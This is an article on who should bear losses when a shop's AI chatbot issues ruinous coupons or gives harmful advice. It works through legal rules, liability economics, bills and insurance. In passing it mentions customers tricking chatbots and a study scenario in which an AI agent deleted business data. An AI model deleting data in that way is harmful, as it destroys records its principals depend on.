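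| Merchant settings | App developer's server, while the merchant sees the current values | Whether the merchant typed 80 instead of 8 |
| Change history | Each company for its own part | What changed shortly before the sale |

The merchant's settings are the best place to start because they are the easiest to check. If the history shows that the merchant saved an 80% discount that morning, that setting is the main cause. If the setting was 8%, the next step is to check the model's request to the coupon tool. If the model requested 8% but the coupon was for 80%, the error is probably in the developer's code. If the model requested 80%, the figure came from the model, and the investigator has to find out why.

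Replaying the conversation can help show whether a model update caused the error. Suppose the developer runs it 10,000 times on each version of the model and gets two coupons above 15% from the old version and 90 from the new one. The update very probably made the error more likely. If both versions produce about 90, the update is not the cause, and the developer has reason to check the instructions. The comparison is impossible if the model provider has withdrawn the old version, as Google did with its preview model.

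It is much easier to prove that the developer could have prevented the loss. A programmer can check in minutes whether the coupon tool's code had a maximum, without knowing why the model chose 80. Even if a replay showed that the update was to blame, that would not excuse a developer that had set no limit.

The merchant may have difficulty getting the developer's code. The EU's disclosure rules for defective products don't cover a purely financial loss. In an English small claim, each side normally has to produce only the documents it intends to rely on, so the developer could withhold its instructions and code unless the judge ordered otherwise. If the customer's own agent placed the order, a signed payment mandate might show what the customer had authorised, but not why the shop's app offered 80% off.

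On the day it discovers the loss, the merchant should therefore save the chat, the coupon's details and a dated screenshot of the settings, and ask the developer in writing to keep the remaining records. The developer should pass the request to the model provider, which may delete its copy within weeks.

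## Which division of liability would prevent the most harm for its cost?

The merchant, the app developer and the model provider could each have done something to prevent the 80% coupon, but at very different costs. Economists who study accident law look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions, which sometimes means accepting a loss that would cost more to prevent.

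### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party is now usually called the least-cost avoider. The Federalist Society, an American lawyers' group, explains the idea with a factory whose pollution makes a nearby home hard to live in. The factory is the least-cost avoider if cleaning up the smoke costs less than moving the household, and the household is if moving costs less.

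Courts rarely know what every precaution would have cost. In 1972, Calabresi and Hirschoff suggested an easier test, which is to hold liable whoever was in the best position to compare the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents and act on the comparison. In the coupon case that is probably the developer, which knows what a discount limit would cost to write and can see how often the app goes wrong across all the shops that use it.

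Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. Often each can only make it less likely, so Shavell models care by both sides. If the injurer spends x on care and the victim spends y, the best combination minimises x + y + p(x, y)h, where p(x, y) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it would cause.

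If the injurer always has to pay in full, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. Both sides choose the right amount of care under a negligence rule, or under a rule that the injurer pays unless the victim was careless. Both rules depend on courts knowing how much care was right.

Strict liability avoids two weaknesses of negligence that matter for software. Under negligence, a court can only judge precautions it can observe, so a company has little reason to spend money on precautions the court can't see, such as thorough private testing. A careful company also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may sell a risky feature too widely.

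When parties don't know which of them is the least-cost avoider, they can all become careless. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that when two parties can't see each other's costs, neither can predict whom a court will blame. Care by either one reduces the risk of liability for both, so each spends too little and hopes the other will act. The developer and the model provider are in roughly this position, since neither knows what the other could do about bad discounts or how much it would cost.

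### A coupon app with 10,000 shops

Some invented figures show how much the choice of precaution matters. Suppose 10,000 shops use the coupon app and 1% of them lose £3,400 each year, or £340,000 in all. There are three possible precautions:

- The developer can add a coupon limit for £20,000 a year, which stops 90% of the losses.
- Each shop can check its settings for £50 a year, which halves its risk. Its expected loss is £34, so the check saves it £17. Shops therefore don't check, and they are right not to.
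- The model provider can retrain its model for £2 million a year, which stops 30% of the losses.

Retraining isn't worth the cost for one app, where it would save £102,000. But the model provider might supply 100 such apps, with total losses of £34 million.

| Precaution across 100 apps | Cost of precaution | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £34 million | £34 million |
| Every shop checks its settings | £50 million | £17 million | £67 million |
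| Model provider retrains | £2 million | £23.8 million | £25.8 million |
| Every developer adds a limit | £2 million | £3.4 million | £5.4 million |
| Limits and retraining | £4 million | £2.38 million | £6.38 million |

Without coupon limits, retraining costs £2 million and prevents £10.2 million of harm. With the limits in place, it prevents only £1.02 million, which is less than it costs. A court that looked at the model provider alone might therefore blame it for not taking a precaution that would not be worth its cost if developers set the limits. Retraining would still cover its cost if it also prevented at least £980,000 a year of other harm that coupon limits don't address, such as false refund promises.

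The example counts the shops' losses in full, although a shop's loss is partly its customer's gain. The customer with the 80% coupon still has £8,000 of furniture. Society loses much less than £3,400, mainly through arguments, failed businesses and the time people spend tricking chatbots. This is one economic reason courts are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss. Nobody gains when a customer breathes in chlorine gas, so preventing £1 of injury justifies more spending than preventing £1 of lost stock.

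### A developer with £50,000

Suppose the developer is strictly liable for every loss but has only £50,000 that creditors can reach. Without a limit, it faces £340,000 in claims and loses its £50,000. With a limit, it spends £20,000 and faces £34,000 in claims, which take the remaining £30,000. It loses the full £50,000 either way, so liability alone gives it no reason to write the limit.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this difficulty in general terms. A party with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because it can't lose more than it has. It therefore takes too little care and is too willing to start a risky activity.

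The coupon developer would lose nothing by paying for the limit, since the £20,000 would go to creditors anyway. If the limit took unpaid evenings of its owners' time instead of money, they would be better off doing nothing. *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care* (Friehe and Tabbach, 2014) shows that a party in the developer's position may even spend too much money on care.

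A negligence rule works better here, as Shavell's analysis predicts. If a court holds the developer liable only for leaving out the limit, the developer can spend £20,000, avoid liability and keep £30,000. The shops then bear the remaining £34,000, or £3.40 each.

The problem also shrinks quickly as the developer's assets grow. A developer with £60,000 would have £6,000 left if it wrote the limit and nothing if it didn't. A profitable business also has future income to protect, so its owners would probably find another £4,000 to avoid bankruptcy. The problem is most serious for developers with little money and little prospect of making more, who may be behind many of the apps in a crowded marketplace.

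### Control, knowledge, profit and blame

Fairness matters as well as cost, and control is the most common ground for assigning responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and would make whoever controls a layer liable for that layer's failures. Under that approach, a merchant named as the system's owner would not be liable for failures in layers it can't control.

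The same party often knows the most about the risk, though not always. For example, the merchant knows that an 80% discount would ruin it, while the developer knows that the tool could issue one. The App Association, a trade group for app developers, wants responsibility to depend on each party's knowledge and ability to reduce a risk. Reed and colleagues would also consider how much each party contributed to the risk. These principles are sensible, but they don't excuse small developers as often as the trade group might hope, because a developer knows its own coupon tool better than anyone.

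Profit is a weaker guide to who should pay for accidents, because every business in the AI chain gains. The merchant, for instance, saves the wages of someone to answer questions, and sometimes the customer gains too. Making whoever gains from a risky activity liable is better suited to a factory and its neighbours.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what happens when people assign blame without considering who had control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators who had been struggling with confusing instruments. A shop owner apologising for a chatbot's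 mistake is in a similar position.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested whom people blame when they can't blame an AI. They gave 199 Americans two invented cases each, from a set of four including a voice-cloning scam and an AI agent that deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

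In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company. In many of these, they scaled up the other shares in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 answers that allowed this comparison, they put more on the victim or user than proportional scaling would have. One participant had given the AI 15% of the fault, then raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and cut the company's from 40% to 30%.

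The participants answered alone online and didn't deliberate as a jury would, and none of the cases involved a shop's chatbot. The results still suggest that a rule that has courts weigh everyone's fault in each case could leave victims and small users of AI bearing more of the loss than their conduct deserves.

### Five rules compared

The coupon example is about whether the shops can pass their losses to somebody else. In the cleaning-product example, an injured customer needs €20,000 from one of the businesses. All five rules could lead to a coupon limit, which cuts the yearly cost of one app from £340,000 to £54,000, but they differ in what could go wrong.

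| Rule | The developer adds a limit if | Yearly cost per app if it doesn't | Who pays the injured customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant pays | Shops can tell which apps have one | £340,000 | The merchant |
| Developer pays | It has enough assets | £340,000 | The developer, as far as it can |
| Model provider pays | The model provider can insist on it | £258,000, with retraining | The model provider |
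| All are jointly liable | The developer has enough assets, or the model provider can insist | £258,000, with retraining | Whichever business she chooses |
| Merchant is protected if it followed instructions | The developer has enough assets and the instructions are reasonable | £340,000 | Normally the developer |

The figures leave out legal costs, which would narrow the gaps. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and litigants' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives through the liability system. At that rate, suing a solvent developer over the ten losses that remain each year would add £34,000, bringing the total to £88,000, still far below £340,000.

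Some harms are too small for any of these rules to work through private lawsuits. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution costing 1 would cut the chance of a harm of 100 from certainty to 1%. Suing would cost a victim 200, so nobody sues and the injurer takes no precaution. If victims were willing to sue, the total expected cost, including legal costs, would fall from 100 to 4. A buyer misled by a false promise about a €60 coat is in much the same position as these victims.

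### Leaving the loss with the merchant

This is close to the current position, because suppliers' contracts cap their liability. The argument for it is that businesses can bargain. A limit costs £2 per shop and saves each shop an average of £30.60, so shops should be willing to pay £2 more for an app that has one. Developers that left it out would lose customers without anyone needing a lawyer.

Weil and Arnold (2025) defend a version of this in the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* on a Californian policy report. They would give model developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to allocate liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to bargain. The exception would cover the woman injured by the cleaning products, so those contracts would not stop her from suing the developer or the model provider as well as the shop.

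Bargaining works only if shops know what they are buying. A merchant can't see whether a coupon tool has a limit, and an average loss of £34 a year is too small to be worth investigating. The shops that lose £3,400 discover the missing limit only after the loss. Reviews might help, though a tool that fails in 1% of shops can still have hundreds of good reviews on its marketplace page.

A 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would go further and shield AI developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. According to PYMNTS, developers would get this protection only if they published a description of the model and its key design specifications. That condition makes the bill more reasonable than a bare disclaimer. But a shopkeeper is not a licensed professional and would learn little about coupon limits from a technical document on a language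 model.

### Making the app developer pay

This is the obvious choice on the coupon figures. A solvent developer compares £54,000 with £340,000 and writes the limit. The remaining losses add £3.40 per shop to the price of the app, and no court has to decide how much care was enough.

Federal law may be moving this way. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety and expects disputes over who will pay. Wu (2026) describes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing AI bills that cover company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer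 Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

In American bills, "developers" usually means the makers of AI systems, which can include both the model provider and a two-person app company. The difference matters because the app company may have only £50,000. If so, making it liable for everything would compensate the shops for only about 15% of their losses and might not produce a limit.

The cleaning-product injury is a harder case for this rule even if the developer can pay. The developer could add a filter for questions about chemicals, and should if it sells the app to household shops. But every developer would have to build and maintain a similar filter. Unlike the right maximum discount, which varies from shop to shop, the danger of mixing bleach with acid is the same everywhere, so the model provider could train its model on that fact once for all of them. The model provider may therefore be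 the least-cost avoider for general knowledge of this kind.

### Making the model provider pay

A large model provider can afford the damages and can see failures across many apps. It can also spread the cost, which with coupon limits in place totals £5.4 million for 100 apps, or £5.40 for each of their million shops. Desai argues in *'Strict liability'* that holding AI companies strictly liable would move risk from the public to the companies seeking to profit. Strict liability also suits model providers better than small developers, because much of a provider's care goes into training and testing that a court would struggle to judge.

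In one of its model bills for US states, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes strict liability only for developers of the most advanced AI models, and only for catastrophic harm. Startups and deployers would be exempt. The bill would not cover a dangerous answer about cleaning products or bad coupons, however many there were.

That restraint makes sense because if the model provider paid for every bad coupon, an app developer would have no reason of its own to write a limit. The provider would have to require one in its contracts and then check the code of every developer it supplies. If it couldn't do that, it would retrain the model, which leaves total costs at £25.8 million, nearly five times as high as with limits. It might also refuse to serve coupon apps, or serve only large developers that it trusts.

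### Making them all liable

Joint and several liability, followed by recourse against whoever was most at fault, works well even when the developer can't afford to cover the harm. Suppose the developer is ultimately responsible for bad coupons but has only £50,000. If the app has no limit, the developer pays £50,000 and the model provider has to cover the other £290,000. With a limit, the provider covers only £4,000. The provider saves £286,000 a year for each app that adds a limit, so it has a strong reason to require one or even pay the £20,000 for it.

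Shavell likewise suggests extending liability to parties that have money and some control over the injurer. A platform fits that description too. It could require merchants to confirm any discount above, say, 50%, and that single check would cover all 100 apps on its marketplace.

Several recent proposals take this approach. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a draft state law written for the same nonprofit, would let courts hold businesses across the AI chain jointly liable. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, each party's share would depend on its actual contribution to the harm, and contracts could not move an advanced model developer's liability onto others. The Institute for Law & AI has also advised Congress to adopt joint and several liability, with some limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar,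 Sridhar and colleagues (2026) think India could learn from the American rule that makes everyone in a product's chain of distribution liable. But the Indian product liability law they discuss excludes commercial and economic loss from its definition of "harm", so the coupon shop would gain nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care would be jointly and severally liable. They think this would protect victims from the misplaced blame seen in their experiment. They leave the split between the deployer and the model's developer mostly to contract, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. Microsoft may be able to negotiate such a contract with OpenAI, but an eight-person app company can't.

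The main danger for a merchant is that the victim could choose to sue it. In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant with 1% of the fault has to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the other defendant has less money. A shop with a building and an insurance policy may look like a better target than a foreign developer that doesn't answer letters. The shop could sue the developer afterwards, but it would recover nothing if the developer had no money.

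Sharing liability can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose an injury is certain to cause €20,000 of harm unless the model provider or the developer spends €12,000 to prevent it, and each expects to pay half of the damages. Prevention is worthwhile overall, but neither will spend €12,000 to save €10,000. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) finds in a theoretical model that the efficiency of joint and several liability depends on whether courts can observe each party's care and on how the parties' actions combine. Recourse based on fault would reduce the problem if the records show who was at fault.

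A milder alternative is a separate duty of care for each business. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would require both AI developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A merchant would probably breach such a duty if it ignored repeated complaints about its chatbot, but probably not if it had never heard of the fault.

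### Protecting merchants who follow instructions

Under the last rule, a merchant that used the app as the developer instructed would not be liable and could recover its own losses from the developer. This resembles Shavell's rule that the injurer pays unless the victim was careless. It is also easy for a shopkeeper to understand.

The AI LEAD Act, Durbin and Hawley's Senate bill, contains much of this rule for claims by injured people. As Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* explains, using a product as its developer intended would not count as the kind of misuse that makes a deployer liable. If the developer never stated the intended use, a court could infer it from the developer's target market and how it distributed the product. The bill has gained some support since its introduction, and PolicyRisk lists Senators Peter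 Welch and Angus King as sponsors since March 2026.

The protection has a large gap, however. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a deployer may have to take on the liability of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, then try to recover the money from it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a deployer can ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. The household shop would therefore be safe if its app came from a rich American company. If the app came from a bankrupt eight-person firm, the shop might owe the injured customer everything, even though it had followed every instruction. This rule protects victims, but it puts the cost of a developer's insolvency on a business that may be just as small.

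Developers could also abuse the rule by demanding too much in their instructions. Suppose the coupon app's manual tells merchants to do the full £50 check every year. A merchant that obeys spends £50 to be sure of compensation, while one that ignores the manual loses only £34 on average. Most would sensibly ignore it and lose their protection. The developer would then owe almost nothing and have no reason to write the limit, and the rule would turn back into "merchant pays".

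A court would have to disregard instructions that cost more than they save, but it should expect a merchant to take cheap precautions. If the developer put the discount setting on one clear screen and asked the merchant to confirm it, the check might take a minute and cost £1. Even with a coupon limit, the check would save the average shop £1.70 if it still halved the risk. The app's design therefore has a good deal of influence on what we can fairly expect of a merchant.

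### Who will insure the mistakes?

Insurance could pay claims that the developer can't, but insurers have been cautious about AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general business liability policies since January 2026. These exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for claims involving almost any use of AI, intended for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. These clauses apply only if an insurer adds them to a policy, so merchants have to check their own policies for them.

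The exclusions matter more for the cleaning-product injury than for the coupon. General liability insurance normally covers a customer's injury, so an AI exclusion could leave the household shop to pay €20,000 itself. Even without an exclusion, this type of insurance would not cover the £3,400 of stock that the coupon shop sold too cheaply. The coupon shop is more likely to benefit from the developer's insurance, if the developer is insured for professional mistakes that cause customers financial losses.

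Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy might apply to a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it might not apply to an app that had always given a ruinous discount once in a thousand conversations, because that app would be performing as expected.

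Few developers with £50,000 would buy full cover voluntarily. Shavell explains that if a party with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of its premium covers losses it would never have had to pay. For the coupon developer without a limit, the share would be about 85%. In any case, liability has to come before insurance. Weil and Arnold argue that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their mistakes unless they are liable for them, since otherwise they have no liability to insure.

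A legal requirement to insure, like the one for drivers, would solve part of this. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, full cover for the coupon app would cost £34 per shop each year if the app had no limit and £3.40 if it had one. Even a developer with little money would then add the limit, at £2 per shop, and save its customers a net £28.60.

This works only if the insurer can check whether the limit exists. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe that care and to weaken it when they can't. If every developer paid the same premium, a fully insured developer would have no reason to spend £20,000. An insurer's engineer can find a coupon limit in a few minutes, but it is much harder to judge whether a system prompt is clear or whether the developer tested the last update properly.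 Compulsory insurance might therefore lead developers to set excellent limits but write their instructions carelessly.

Requiring developers to hold a minimum amount of money would be simpler to enforce but cruder. To ensure that they could pay £340,000 in claims, the law would have to exclude every developer with less, including those that had already reduced their expected losses to £34,000. Shavell warns that such rules can keep out businesses that are willing to pay for the harm they are likely to cause. The requirement would also favour the largest app companies, which might then raise their prices.

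Apps are harder to insure when many of them depend on one model. When accidents are independent, an insurer can predict roughly how many of a million shops will have a bad year. But a faulty update to that model could affect all 100 coupon apps in the same week, and an insurer that covered most of them might face a year's claims at once. The insurer could cap its total payout, charge more or cover a mix of apps built on different models, but it would need to know which model each app uses.

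Compulsory insurance has made little progress in Europe. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for it for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's 2022 liability proposal, since withdrawn, left the question to a later review. Even the Parliament's version would probably not have covered the coupon app, because giving away furniture is not the kind of risk European lawmakers meant by "high-risk".
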